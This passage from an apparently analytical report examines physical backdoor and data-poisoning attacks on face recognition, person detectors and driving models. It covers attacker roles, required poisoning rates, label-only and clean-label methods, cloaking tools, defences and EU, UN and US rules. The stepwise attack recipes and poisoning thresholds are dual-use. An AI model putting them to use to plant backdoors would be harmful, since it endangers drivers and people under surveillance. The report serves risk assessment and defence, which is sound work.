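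When the attacker knew which recognition model the system used, the attack worked in more than 70 percent of cases with fewer than ten attempts. When the attacker used a substitute model, it worked in about 15 percent. Malicious updates all push the template in the same direction, while natural changes vary more. A detector based on this difference caught over 99 percent of attacks after two updates, but it also raised some false alarms. At the setting where false alarms and missed attacks were equally common, its error rates were 7 to 14 percent.

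Despite the paper's title, this attack leaves the model unchanged and needs no trigger once it is complete. The likely attackers are people with repeated access to the victim's device or door, such as a partner or colleague. An operator can block the attack by turning off automatic updates or allowing them only after the user enters a PIN.

### People who altered their own photographs

Many ordinary people have already tried to poison face recognition to protect their privacy. Fawkes, a free tool released in 2020, slightly alters a person's photographs before they go online. The changes are hard to see, but they shift the numerical description that a face recognition model computes. If a company scrapes the altered photographs, its system should fail to recognise an ordinary photograph of the same person. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues,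 2021) reports more than 500,000 downloads of Fawkes.

The cloaking tool Fawkes poisons data without planting a backdoor, because its users want the system to fail on every normal picture of them, with no trigger. Often the altered pictures aren't even used to train a model. In the main experiments by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, the recognition model was already trained, and it compared new faces with the scraped reference pictures. Cloaking then works more like an attack on an enrolment database.

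The researchers tested Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, on more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each run, one person altered all of their online pictures. The tools worked well against an older model, which misidentified protected people 55 to 77 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for unprotected people.

The researchers then showed two ways to defeat the protection. A company can run the public tools on faces it already has and train its model to give the altered and unaltered versions similar descriptions. After that, people who had used the tools were no harder to recognise than anyone else. A company can also wait for better models. The updated Fawkes of April 2021 completely fooled the model it had been designed against but failed against MagFace, a model published a month earlier. LowKey fooled MagFace but failed against a model the researchers had adapted from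 CLIP, OpenAI's general image model.

Updating Fawkes did not help people who had used the old version. When half of a person's pictures carried the original changes and half the new ones, a model that the new version alone could fool had an error rate of only 6 percent. A single unaltered picture online was enough to weaken the protection greatly, and most people already had unaltered pictures online. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that users cannot win this contest, because they cannot change a picture after a company has copied it, while the company can keep changing its model.

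Their tests favored the tools in one respect, because all the pictures were already cropped and aligned. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) measured how cropping and alignment affect newer cloaking methods. Most published tests had skipped alignment and given the model a whole photograph or a roughly cropped face. On 1,000 photographs, realistic processing reduced the success rate of a standard method from 54.8 to 24.4 percent. The success rate of the researchers' own method fell only from 92.9 to 86.0 percent.

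The loss was largely avoidable. When Parlayıcı and colleagues accounted for the alignment step when computing the changes, the success rate under realistic processing rose to 74.6 percent for the standard method and 98.2 percent for their own. Cloaking can therefore still work against current models. The objection about future models remains, since they can be applied to the same pictures years later.

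A backdoor poisoner must also finalize the poisoned pictures before knowing which model will be trained on them. This matters less if the trigger is a visible object, because each model trained on the pictures can learn the object. Le Roux and colleagues planted backdoors in all five of the extraction architectures they tried.

### Person detectors and camera suppliers

Many surveillance systems detect people without identifying them. A person detector draws a box around each human figure, and other software counts the boxes or raises an alarm when one enters a restricted area. Le Roux and colleagues note that earlier research has produced backdoors that make object detectors miss an object, mistake it for something else or report one that isn't there. An intruder would want the detector to miss them, for example when they wear a particular shirt.

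A backdoor that makes a person detector ignore anyone wearing a particular shirt needs no enrolment and therefore no accomplice. Since it works for any wearer, person detectors are a more natural target for outside criminals than face recognition. The possible poisoners are the camera maker, the supplier of the video analysis software and whoever trained the public model that either of them started from. The attack defeats only the automatic alarm, so a guard watching the screen or anyone reviewing the recording would still see the intruder. Burglars can often achieve as much by covering the lens or using an entrance that the camera doesn't face.

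Governments have excluded several camera suppliers, mainly Chinese ones. In November 2022, the US Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new surveillance cameras from Hikvision and Dahua, citing an unacceptable risk to national security. That month, the British government told its departments to stop installing cameras at sensitive sites if the maker was subject to China's National Intelligence Law. It cited the threat to the country and the equipment's growing capability and connectivity. Canada ordered Hikvision to close its Canadian business in June 2025, also on national security grounds.

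None of these governments publicly showed that a supplier had planted a backdoor in a vision model. Their stated concerns fit simpler kinds of misuse, such as watching the video remotely or entering other parts of the network through the camera, which ordinary software flaws already make possible. In 2021, a security researcher found a flaw in many Hikvision cameras that let an outsider take full control without a password, and the company released a fix. A supplier that controls a camera's software can also switch off an alarm or replace the picture without anyone wearing a trigger. The exclusions are evidence that governments distrust these suppliers, but they don't help much in estimating how likely a physical backdoor is.

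### The European rule on data poisoning

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data, which it calls data poisoning. It also covers attacks on pretrained components, so vendors must also consider models trained by other companies.

The high-risk list includes remote biometric identification, such as a camera network that compares passers-by with a watchlist. It excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm a person's claimed identity, such as many phone locks and office door systems. This part of the rule therefore does not cover many of the systems that an impersonator would most want to fool. It also does not cover a detector that only counts people, because the detector does not identify them, although it could be high-risk for another reason,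 such as its use as a safety component in critical infrastructure.

The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems on this list, so buyers should check which date is in force. Under the original text, a system on the market before the starting date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. For some time, Article 15 may therefore not apply to a camera network installed years ago, and its buyer would have to request evidence about the training data through the purchase contract.

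## Who could poison driving systems

Unlike face recognition vendors, the biggest developers of driving systems train on video from their own or their customers' cars, so an outsider can't get access to their data by buying a lapsed domain. But anyone can put an object where those cars will film it. Whether that is enough to plant a physical backdoor depends on what the developer does with the video.

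### From the street to the finished model

Suppose a driverless taxi films a stop sign with a yellow sticker on it. In the posts *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) and *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the American robotaxi company Waymo describes how it turns such footage into a new version of its driving software.

A self-driving car records its surroundings with cameras, lidar and radar. Anyone who can reach a road sign can change how it looks in the camera images, but altering the recorded files requires access to the car's computer or the company's storage. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle vision, treats these as separate capabilities and does not assume that one attacker has both.

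Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, and an evaluation model called the Critic flags poor driving in the recordings. Riders and local residents also send feedback. If a taxi stops correctly at a sign with an odd sticker, there is nothing to flag, and the picture may never reach the training set. An employee who can change the Critic or the search for useful footage could still get it in. Tesla's cars instead use automatic rules to capture rare cases, according to EVBase's *Tesla Unveils Advanced AI and Simulation Tools*, and the stickered sign might count as one.

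Developers who select unusual pictures for training can inadvertently help an attacker. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies active learning, in which developers label only the new pictures that the current model is least certain about. The attacker adds a faint pattern to pictures of one class and adjusts them to make the model as uncertain as possible. People then label the pictures correctly. Altering 0.5 to 1 percent of the incoming pictures gave attack success rates of up to 94 percent. However, this attacker has a copy of the current model and edits image files, and the experiments used only small benchmark pictures, such as clothing and house numbers. An attacker who puts stickers on real objects could use only the general idea that strange-looking things get selected.

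Waymo labels the selected recordings automatically. Where the car drove badly, Waymo also generates better driving for the model to learn from, so a label may be an object's name or a path the car should have taken. The engineers who maintain the labelling models could corrupt these labels, as could anyone who supplied part of those models.

Neither post describes people checking individual labels, so quite possibly nobody ever looks at the stickered sign. Waymo's engineers concentrate on the most complex cases, and experts help judge whether a new version is ready. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), a fact sheet on the chipmaker's open driving models, reports that people have verified the written explanations of the driving for 1,450 training clips, about half a percent of the 306,152 clips in its public dataset.

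To retrain its system, Waymo first trains large "teacher" models, then trains smaller "student" models to imitate them, because the large ones are too big to run in a car. Anyone who controls the training run or the stored weights could plant a backdoor without altering any images. The driving model, the simulator and the Critic all derive from one foundation model. If a backdoor in that model survived the adaptation to each task, it could affect both the car and the Critic, which grades the car's driving.

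Waymo then tests the new version in simulation and releases it only if its safety review finds no unreasonable risk. These tests would reveal the backdoor only if a simulated scene contained the trigger, and the staff who choose the scenes could leave it out. In the car, a separate safety layer checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo's cars also use detailed maps, which may show a permanent stop sign that the camera model has misread, but not a temporary one put up that morning.

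### Data vendors, labelling contractors and staff

In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) consider a dishonest data vendor or labelling firm as the attacker. The trigger is two traffic cones close together near a lane line, one upright and one fallen over. The attacker adds the cones to road images and bends the lane line in the annotations.

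Han and colleagues poisoned 20 of 3,626 training pictures using a particular arrangement of traffic cones. When the cones were present, the four models they tested misjudged the direction of the road by 16 to 25 degrees on average. Normal models were off by 1 to 3 degrees on the same pictures. Twenty pictures could fit in one worker's batch, but a worker who only draws lane lines cannot add cones. Nor could the worker realistically wait for the arrangement to appear, since the researchers chose it partly because they could not find it in common traffic datasets. A firm that supplies both the pictures and the annotations is much better placed to carry out the attack, as is a labeller with an accomplice who sets out cones where the developer's cars drive.

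A labeller may not even need the trigger in the pictures. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) describes an attack called FLIP, which changes only labels:

1. The attacker trains models on a copy of the data with an ordinary backdoor and records how their weights change.
2. The attacker then searches for labels on the clean pictures that would push a new model along the same course.
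3. The victim trains on the untouched pictures with those labels and gets the same backdoor.

In one example of the FLIP attack, 1,297 of the 1,500 changed labels were on pictures of trucks, and 1,209 of the new labels were "deer". An independent labeller would easily notice mistakes like these. To plan the attack, someone also needs the pictures and enough computing power to train models on them, which an ordinary labeller is unlikely to have. FLIP works on pictures with one label each, so it would have to be adapted for road scenes, which have many boxes and lane lines.

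Checking labels is not enough when the vendor also supplies the pictures. In another attack by Han and colleagues, the full-size picture shows an ordinary road with correct annotations and no cones. When the training software shrinks it, hidden pixel changes turn it into a road with cones that bends the other way. The annotation is now wrong, although a reviewer who saw the original would have approved it. The attacker has to know which shrinking method the developer uses, but only a few are common. Developers can defend against this attack by inspecting the pictures after shrinking.

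Employees with access to data selection, labelling or training can poison a driving model without going through a vendor or contractor. Unlike employees of face recognition vendors, they also don't need an accomplice at a customer's site, because driving systems have no enrolment. Once the developer sends out the model in a software update, anyone who knows the trigger can use it against any car running that version.

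### Drivers who upload footage

openpilot is an open-source driver-assistance system that people install in their own cars. By default it uploads driving data to its maker, comma, which uses the data to train models, according to *openpilot Documentation*. Any owner can therefore contribute to the training data.

*openpilot 0.11*, comma's account of a 2026 release, describes a training method that doesn't use labels. The company first trains a simulator on 2.5 million minutes of video from users' cars. Given some video frames and a steering or acceleration command, the simulator predicts the next frame and the car's future actions. The company then trains a small driving model inside the simulator to take the actions that the simulator predicts.

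In this method, the human driver's behaviour serves as the label. A car owner could put an unusual object beside a road and swerve whenever it came into view, and the footage would pair the object with the swerve. This is close to dirty-label poisoning, since the owner controls both the picture and the response.

It would also be tedious, because an owner who filmed the object for ten seconds at a time would have to pass it 1,500 times to record 250 minutes. That is one ten-thousandth of the footage, the share that worked in the sunglasses experiment by Chen and colleagues. A driving simulator is very different from a face classifier, so this gives only a sense of scale. The driving model must also learn the rule from the simulator, which is likely only if the object appears in the simulated drives. comma could look for repeated passes of the same spot or limit the footage it takes from one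 device, although the release notes don't mention either measure.

Most car owners cannot volunteer footage in this way. Mobileye (2026), a large supplier of driver-assistance technology, tells owners that cars with its equipment collect road data only when the company needs it. An owner can still drive past a staged object, but has no more influence than any other passer-by over which footage is selected.

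### Building on open driving models

A developer without a large fleet can start from someone else's model. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models take video from several cameras and produce a path for the car and a written explanation. In August 2026, NVIDIA released the largest, Alpamayo 2 Super, under a licence that allows commercial use. Developers run it in data centres and use its outputs to train the smaller models that go into cars.

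Developers can also use it to pick out interesting scenes, label their own footage and grade their smaller models, according to NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*. One outside model may therefore influence data selection, labelling, training and testing, even if a company films all its footage with its own cars.

If the trigger never appears in the developer's footage, a backdoored teacher gives the student no direct examples of the backdoor. But a supplier who knew where the developer's cars drove could have the trigger object placed there. FLIP also suggests that labels alone can sometimes implant a backdoor, so footage without the trigger is not complete protection.

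The buyer has few ways to check such a model. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 2 Super on about 115,000 hours of private video, but its public dataset has only 1,700 hours. Good test scores are weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a driving model with a backdoor triggered by graffiti. The poisoned model outscored the unattacked one on most ordinary measures, so a buyer comparing test scores might well have chosen it.

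The same risk applies to smaller components. Many vision systems start from a pretrained encoder, which converts pictures into numbers for other models to use. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey covering robots and vehicles, warns that a single compromised encoder can pass its backdoor to every task built on it. NVIDIA, like other commercial suppliers, would risk losing customers if it planted a backdoor, so the culprit is more likely to be an intruder or someone who uploads an altered copy. NVIDIA tells users to trust only the copies in its own accounts on Hugging Face.

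Open driving datasets offer attackers fewer opportunities. NVIDIA distributes its clips as files, not as a list of web addresses, so the lapsed-domain attack does not apply. An attacker would need access to the collection or to a developer's copy. The licence also expires 12 months after the first download, so a developer investigating a suspected backdoor two years later may no longer have the right to use the training data.

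It is hard to say how common such developers were in 2026. Downloads of the Alpamayo models rose from over 400,000 at the end of May to over 600,000 in August, but NVIDIA warns against treating downloads as evidence of use in production. The company named Lucid, JLR and Uber as interested and expected the first production cars with models derived from Alpamayo around the end of 2026 or early 2027. So in August many people were experimenting with these models, but probably no production cars were using them. In *Nvidia Alpamayo democratizes autonomy and shifts value away from in-house stacks*, S&P Global expects carmakers to have to choose between the speed of such a platform and control over their own technology.

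These figures leave out developers who use an open encoder or a public dataset inside an otherwise private system. The access survey by Grosse and colleagues included too few people from carmakers and their suppliers to estimate how many such developers there are. Even Waymo used Gemini, a general model from its sister company Google, to train the part of its foundation model that interprets unusual scenes. An assessor should therefore ask where each component came from as well as who owns the cars.

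### Someone who only places objects beside the road

A person with no access to any computer can put yellow stickers on fifty stop signs. If the developer's cars film the signs and they are labeled correctly, the model learns that a stop sign with a sticker is a stop sign, which makes it harder to use the stickers to fool it later. The attack can work only if the labels are wrong or the model learns a false rule from correct ones.

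The attacker could put stickers only on speed-limit signs. The model might then learn to treat a sticker as evidence of a speed-limit sign, and a sticker on a stop sign could later mislead it. But like clean-label attacks in general, this one is weak because the model can already recognise a speed-limit sign from its shape and number, so it gains little from learning about the sticker.

Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Bait and Switch*, tested a version of this attack in a driving simulator. A traffic-light classifier trained in one town was only 65.51 percent accurate in another, so its developer retrained it there with honest human labels. During the retraining, the attacker showed a different animal on electronic billboards for each traffic-light colour, so that a dog, for example, always appeared with green. Later the attacker switched the animals.

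With normal retraining, the classifier reached 98.25 percent accuracy, even with billboards in the scenes. The attack reduced this considerably:

| Traffic lights with a billboard during retraining (of 37) | Accuracy after the switch |
|---|---|
| 3 | 77% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 9 | 64% |
| 18 | 62% |
| 37 | 33.89% |

The lowest figure is about what guessing among three colours would give. The false rule also affected other junctions. When the researchers moved the billboards to different lights for the test, accuracy after poisoning three lights was 85 percent. Moving the billboards by a few metres made little difference.

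The experiment shows that roadside staging can mislead a model even when every label is correct. But three of the town's 37 traffic lights is 8 percent, and a developer that combines data from many cities would dilute that share heavily. The attacker must also keep the billboards synchronised with the lights throughout data collection, which is conspicuous. The experiment measured lost accuracy, not how often the model gave an answer the attacker had chosen, and no car acted on the mistakes.

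Other evidence is further from driving. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) notes that earlier studies of physical triggers mostly used wrong labels. It tests physical triggers in correctly labelled images, but only for recognising faces and animals. The lane attack by Han and colleagues that uses correct annotations requires editing pixels, which an attacker cannot do from the roadside.

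Automatic labelling gives the attacker another chance, because the labelling model may make mistakes that a person would not. *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning* (2024) cites an attack on semi-supervised learning, in which a model learns from a few labelled pictures and many unlabelled ones. The attacker altered only unlabelled pictures, at a poisoning rate of 0.2 percent, and the attack succeeded 97 percent of the time. Controlling the labels therefore seems less essential than it once did, although this attacker did supply altered picture files.

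An attacker on the road would need an object that makes the labelling model mislabel a stop sign. If the developer missed the error, the car's model would learn it during retraining. But an object that fools the labelling model may also fool the car directly, as an adversarial patch does, and then the attacker would have no reason to wait for retraining. Waiting is worthwhile mainly if the labelling model has a weakness that the car's model doesn't yet share.

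None of these experiments tested the whole sequence of filming by a real fleet, selection, automatic labelling and retraining. For now, staging triggers at the roadside is more plausible as a way to help an insider than as a complete attack. The outsider would get the trigger into the footage, and a labeller or engineer would supply the wrong labels.

### Component suppliers and states

Some carmakers buy a complete perception system from a supplier. The supplier controls the model and can poison it as easily as a carmaker's staff could poison one built in-house. A camera maker, like the suppliers of surveillance cameras, can replace the images its cameras produce, so it doesn't need a trigger.

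An attacker could also target the car's computer. *Safety in Embodied AI* lists a method that plants a backdoor by flipping bits of a model's weights in memory, without poisoning any training data. Signed software updates do not prevent this, because the stored file stays intact. An attacker would have to do it in each car, so the method suits an attack on one passenger better than an attack on a fleet.

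A state could compel a supplier to help. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security warns in *Connected Vehicles* that China or Russia may force companies to share data or allow remote access to cars in the United States. With remote access, a state could interfere with many cars at once without sending anyone to the roadside.

### What the rules require

| Rule | Status | Data and suppliers | Main gap |
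|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Binding in the EU for all new vehicles since July 2024; the US does not apply it | Carmakers must manage cybersecurity risks, including those from suppliers | Does not name poisoned training data |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Voluntary; published in 2021 | Threat analysis over the vehicle's life; agreed duties between carmaker and supplier | Not specific to machine learning |
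| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary; published in December 2024 | Requirements and checks for the datasets behind AI components | Mainly about errors, not sabotage |
| US connected-vehicle rule | Binding; software ban from model year 2027, hardware ban from 2030 | Bans certain products linked to China or Russia | Based on who supplies the software, not on how it behaves |

Under Regulation 155, a carmaker must get its cybersecurity management approved before it can sell a new type of vehicle. The regulation's list of threats includes staff who misuse their access to the carmaker's servers. Carmakers must also consider other relevant risks, so an approval authority could ask about training data. Many carmakers use ISO/SAE 21434 to show that they comply.

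ISO/PAS 8800 covers training data more directly. NVIDIA says the written explanations from its driving models support safety work in line with this specification. These explanations can help engineers find ordinary mistakes, but a backdoored model can produce sensible ones whenever the trigger is absent.

The American rule covers passenger vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). According to BIS, it applies to connectivity systems and to software that lets a car operate without a driver. A model that only assists a driver may therefore fall outside the part on driving software. Manufacturers and importers must file declarations that they have examined their supply chains, and DLA Piper (2026) gives 17 March 2026 as the start of compliance. BIS has since issued three general authorisations that narrow the restrictions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Import Ban on Connected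 Vehicles Narrowed with General Authorizations*.

The rule also exempts software developed before 17 March 2026, provided that no company linked to China or Russia has modified it since, according to the law firm Honigman's *Navigating New BIS Regulations*. A backdoor already in such software would remain.

Models that help with training but never run in the car are probably outside the ban as well. NVIDIA's labelling software, for example, can run Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the developer's own computers. Qwen's labels would influence the finished driving model, but a declaration about the software in the car might not mention them. A buyer concerned about this route should ask which models labelled the training data.

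## Estimating how much poisoned data is needed and whether it survives

Published estimates of how much training data an attacker must poison to plant a backdoor range from a quarter of the images to one in ten thousand. Training sets differ enormously in size, and some models learn a backdoor far more easily than others. To judge a particular system, an assessor has to convert the poisoning rate into a number of images, then estimate how many would get through the developer's data preparation with the attacker's labels intact.

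### Everyday objects on ten faces

Wenger and colleagues built what they believed was the first large set of photographs for testing real objects as triggers. They used a phone to take 3,205 pictures of 10 volunteers, indoors and outdoors. The volunteers wore no trigger in 535 pictures. In the other 2,670, they wore one of seven objects: sunglasses, a bandana, coloured dot stickers, white tape, clip-on earrings or one of two temporary tattoos.

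The researchers started with three common networks (VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet) pretrained on large face datasets. They replaced each network's last layer and trained only the last two layers on the new photographs. Each poisoned model had one trigger and one target person, and the results are averages over all ten possible targets.

The three middle columns below give attack success rates when a quarter of the training pictures were poisoned. The right-hand column gives the rates for a weaker attacker, who supplied the pictures of only 10 of the 75 people in the training set.

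| Trigger | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet | VGG16, weaker attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Bandana | 98% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 99% | 95% | 97% |
| Dot stickers | 100% | 98% | 96% | 85% |
| White tape | 98% | 95% | 81% | 68% |
| Earrings | 69% | 58% | 85% | not tested |

Models without a backdoor output the target's name about 10 percent of the time, the chance rate for ten people. Apart from the earrings, only the white tape on DenseNet had a success rate below 90 percent in the main experiment. Poisoning also made some models less accurate on ordinary faces. They recognised 99 to 100 percent of these faces before poisoning, but ResNet50 and DenseNet recognised only about 90 percent when the dot stickers were the trigger. A careful developer might notice that drop on such an easy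 task.

The earrings failed because of where people wear them. When the researchers digitally moved them to the middle of the face, the success rate on VGG16 rose from 69 to 99 percent, while moving the bandana and sunglasses down to the neck lowered their rates to 72 and 81 percent. Face models rely mostly on the centre of the face, so a good trigger has to be worn where a guard supervising enrolment can see it.

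Wenger and colleagues say their attack needs a poisoning rate of 15 to 25 percent. Their training set held only 428 ordinary pictures, 80 percent of the total, so an outsider would have to add about 76 poisoned pictures to reach 15 percent and about 143 to reach 25 percent. Those are modest numbers, but the pictures would be hard to hide because all of them carried the target's name, and each volunteer had only about 43 ordinary training pictures. Anyone who looked through the target's folder would have found mostly pictures of other people in bandanas.

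The same team ran a small test on nine kinds of household object, such as mugs and backpacks, with a yellow emoji sticker as the trigger. The attack success rate exceeded 90 percent at a poisoning rate of about 10 percent, so the effect is not limited to faces.

### Weaker attackers and pasted objects

In the test with 75 people, the attacker resembled a dishonest crowdworker. The researchers mixed their 10 volunteers with 65 public figures from the PubFig dataset and poisoned a quarter of the data the attacker contributed. The target was one of the public figures, whose real pictures the attacker could not alter. The sunglasses, bandana and tattoos worked almost as well as before, but the stickers and tape lost much more of their effectiveness.

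The team also tried training sets with up to 500 people, adjusting the last five layers of the network, and the sunglasses and bandana triggers still worked more than 95 percent of the time. An attacker can therefore succeed without poisoning every person's pictures. However, the attacker must control the labels on the pictures they contribute, so someone who can only change files at an old web address couldn't carry out this attack.

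The attacker also doesn't need volunteers to pose, because images of the trigger can quickly be pasted onto downloaded photos of faces. Wenger and colleagues photographed the sunglasses and bandana against a blank background, cut them out and pasted them onto ordinary portraits. Models trained on these images responded to the real objects about as strongly as to the pasted ones. Le Roux and colleagues prepared their poison similarly, from 20 photographs of a real sticky note.

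Ordinary objects can activate a physical backdoor by accident. More than half of 26 common accessories activated the bandana backdoor over 50 percent of the time, with hats and headbands among the worst. Only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever activated the sunglasses backdoor, because the training data included ordinary pictures of three volunteers wearing glasses, labeled with their correct names. When the researchers removed those three people and retrained the models, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time.

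False alarms like these could reveal the attack during routine testing. An attacker can reduce them by adding correctly labelled pictures of similar objects, but must then slip more pictures into the training set. A large commercial training set already contains many people in glasses, so the attacker would probably need to add fewer of these pictures.

### Why the results may not carry over to strangers' faces

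All of these models were closed-set classifiers. An open-set model also learns to sort its training pictures by person, but the developer then discards the layer that picks the name and keeps only the numerical descriptions of the pictures. A backdoor that sits mostly in the discarded layer disappears with it.

Voth and colleagues found that conventional backdoors worked in simple classification but did poorly in open-set recognition. Models trained with these backdoors on between 5 and 100 people were bad at recognising anyone. With 100 people and a hat as the trigger, one model missed 41 percent of genuine matches between ordinary photographs when set to allow one false match in a thousand, so no vendor would release it.

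To fix this, they changed the training loss so that one part keeps the model's behaviour normal without the trigger and the other produces the malicious behaviour with it. This worked, but only someone who controls the training code can change the loss.

Le Roux and colleagues succeeded by poisoning the data alone. They pasted a trigger onto pictures of random people and relabelled all the pictures as one identity. Training pushes the model to describe pictures of one identity similarly, and these pictures have only the trigger in common, so the model learns to describe faces by the trigger. Their training set also had thousands of identities. The earlier attempt may have failed partly because its training set had few people, although no experiment has isolated that factor.

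### Turning a poisoning rate into a number of images

The main open-set experiments used a poisoning rate of 5 percent. Le Roux and colleagues then lowered the rate in steps for one model, MobileFaceNet, and one trigger, a small patch of random pixels in the corner of the face image. At a rate of 0.05 percent, between 99.5 and 100 percent of the trigger-bearing pairs matched, depending on the test set. At 0.01 percent, only 0.4 to 4.2 percent matched. They tested no rate in between, so the threshold for this trigger could be anywhere in that fivefold range.

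In a training set of a million images, the poisoning rate that worked equals 500 images, and the rate that failed equals 100. The table gives the equivalent counts for other dataset sizes, including two of the face datasets exposed to the lapsed-domain attack. It also gives the highest poisoning rate an attacker could reach under one name if the developer kept at most 100 images per person.

| Images in the training set | Poison at 0.0005 (worked) | Poison at 0.0001 (failed) | Highest rate with a cap of 100 per person |
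|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (FaceScrub) | 50 | 10 | 0.001 |
| 1 million | 500 | 100 | 0.0001 |
| 2.6 million (VGG Face) | 1,300 | 260 | 0.00004 |
| 10 million | 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.00001 |

Le Roux and colleagues recommend combining the cap with large datasets that cover many identities. As the table shows, a cap of 100 limits the attacker to a rate of 0.0001 in a set of a million images, and that rate failed. In a set of 100,000, the same cap allows twice the rate that worked, and the developer would have to keep only ten pictures of each person to get down to 0.0001. A cap is therefore a good defence for vendors with millions of images, but not for a company fine-tuning on a small collection of its own.

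For $1,000, a buyer of lapsed domains could control about 600 FaceScrub pictures, twelve times the 50 in the table. But the attack needs 50 pictures under a single name, and FaceScrub covers 530 people, so the buyer would get about one picture per person if the lapsed domains were spread evenly.

An attacker may be able to avoid the cap by spreading the poison over many names, because the cap limits only the poison under each name and not the total. Le Roux and colleagues tried to build a trigger that would let its wearer pass for anyone by pasting it onto random pictures and shuffling the labels among identities. The trigger did not do that, but when they tested the extraction models alone, 95.5 to 100 percent of pairs in which both people wore it matched each other. The figures were lower inside a complete system, and the poisoning rate was 5 percent, so spreading may not work at a rate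 of 0.0005.

### Batch size and the forgetting explanation

A model trains on small groups of images called batches and adjusts its weights after each batch. Le Roux and colleagues used batches of 1,024 images and suggest that the attack failed at a poisoning rate of 0.0001 because the model forgot the trigger between poisoned batches. At that rate, about one batch in ten contains a poisoned image, compared with about four in ten at a rate of 0.0005.

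If they are right, the dangerous poisoning rate depends on batch size, which attackers seldom know. With batches of 256, the rate would have to be about 0.002 for poison to turn up as often as it did in the successful run. With batches of 5,120, 0.0001 might be enough. Both figures are extrapolated from a single batch size. A bigger or more distinctive trigger might also work at lower rates than the corner patch did.

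The speed at which models learn a trigger gave the researchers an idea for a defence, which they call early identity pruning. When they trained from scratch, the poisoned identity usually became easy for the model sooner than any real person did. The defence uses this as follows:

1. Train normally for 500 batches while recording how often the model gets each identity right.
2. Delete the identity with the best score from the training set.
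3. Repeat every 500 batches until ten identities have gone.

The attack success rate had dropped to zero by batch 3,000 in all five network designs tested. The finished models performed about as well as normal ones, even though the defence had discarded pictures of nine people whose data wasn't poisoned. Losing ten identities would matter little to a vendor with thousands. The defence should work less well if the poison is spread over more than ten identities or the model learns the trigger slowly.

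### Poison with correct labels

*Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* points out that wrong labels can expose poison to a human reviewer. The simplest clean-label attack avoids this by adding correctly labeled pictures of the target wearing the trigger. In *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) tried this with sunglasses and five pairs of volunteers, aiming to make the model mistake one member of each pair for the other. The attack never worked for four pairs, even when one in ten of the target's training pictures showed the sunglasses. For the fifth pair it reached a success rate of 81.5 percent, but the model made the same mistake 26 percent of the time without any poison, probably because the target's everyday glasses resembled the sunglasses.

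Dao and colleagues had much more success with a method that leaves the trigger out of the training pictures altogether:

1. The attacker photographs an accomplice wearing the sunglasses.
2. On a copy of the model, the attacker works out how the weights would change if the model trained on those photographs under the target's name.
3. The attacker makes faint changes to correctly labelled pictures of the target, choosing them so that training on these pictures moves the weights in nearly the same direction.
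4. The developer trains on the altered pictures, and the finished model takes the accomplice in sunglasses for the target.

The method succeeded 85 to 100 percent of the time when the researchers altered 5 or 10 percent of the target's pictures. Each volunteer had about 334 ordinary pictures, so 5 percent is roughly 17, far fewer than the 76 mislabelled pictures in the earlier study of ten volunteers. Each pixel could change by up to 16 out of 255 brightness levels. When the researchers halved that limit and altered 5 percent of the pictures, the success rate fell to between 0 and 23 percent for four of the five pairs.

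The results for animals were much weaker. The researchers tried to make a model mistake a cat with a tennis ball for another animal, such as a fox, and succeeded 5 to 36 percent of the time. They think sunglasses work better because sunglasses hide the eyes, which a face model depends on, while a tennis ball leaves most of the cat visible. A small sticker on a large road sign may work more like the tennis ball than the sunglasses.

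The experiments also assume that the attacker can access the training data and knows the network's design, and the face model had to distinguish only ten people. In the 2026 version of the work, *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, the attack worked whether the developer retrained only the final layer or the whole network. In some of the hardest physical tests, it outperformed attacks that used wrong labels.

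For open-set recognition, the evidence on poisoning with correct labels is mixed. Le Roux and colleagues added triggers to pictures of one identity without changing any labels. In MobileFaceNet, a small patch made only 4.1 percent of pairs match, while a wave pattern over the whole face reached 92.2 percent. A mask-like pattern reached 97.5 percent, but a pattern of the same type scored 97.1 percent on an unpoisoned model, so the 97.5 percent figure is poor evidence for the backdoor.

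### Object detectors

Most studies of detectors have poisoned a larger share of the training data than the lowest rates used for face recognition. Le Roux and colleagues poisoned 5 to 10 percent of the training images for RetinaFace, a face detector, and tested two networks inside it. Nearly all versions learned the backdoor, with success rates from 77 to 99.6 percent. The exception was a faint wave pattern meant to make the detector misplace the eyes and mouth. It worked 87 percent of the time with the smaller network but 0.6 percent with the larger one, so a result for one network doesn't reliably predict the result for another, even within the same detector.

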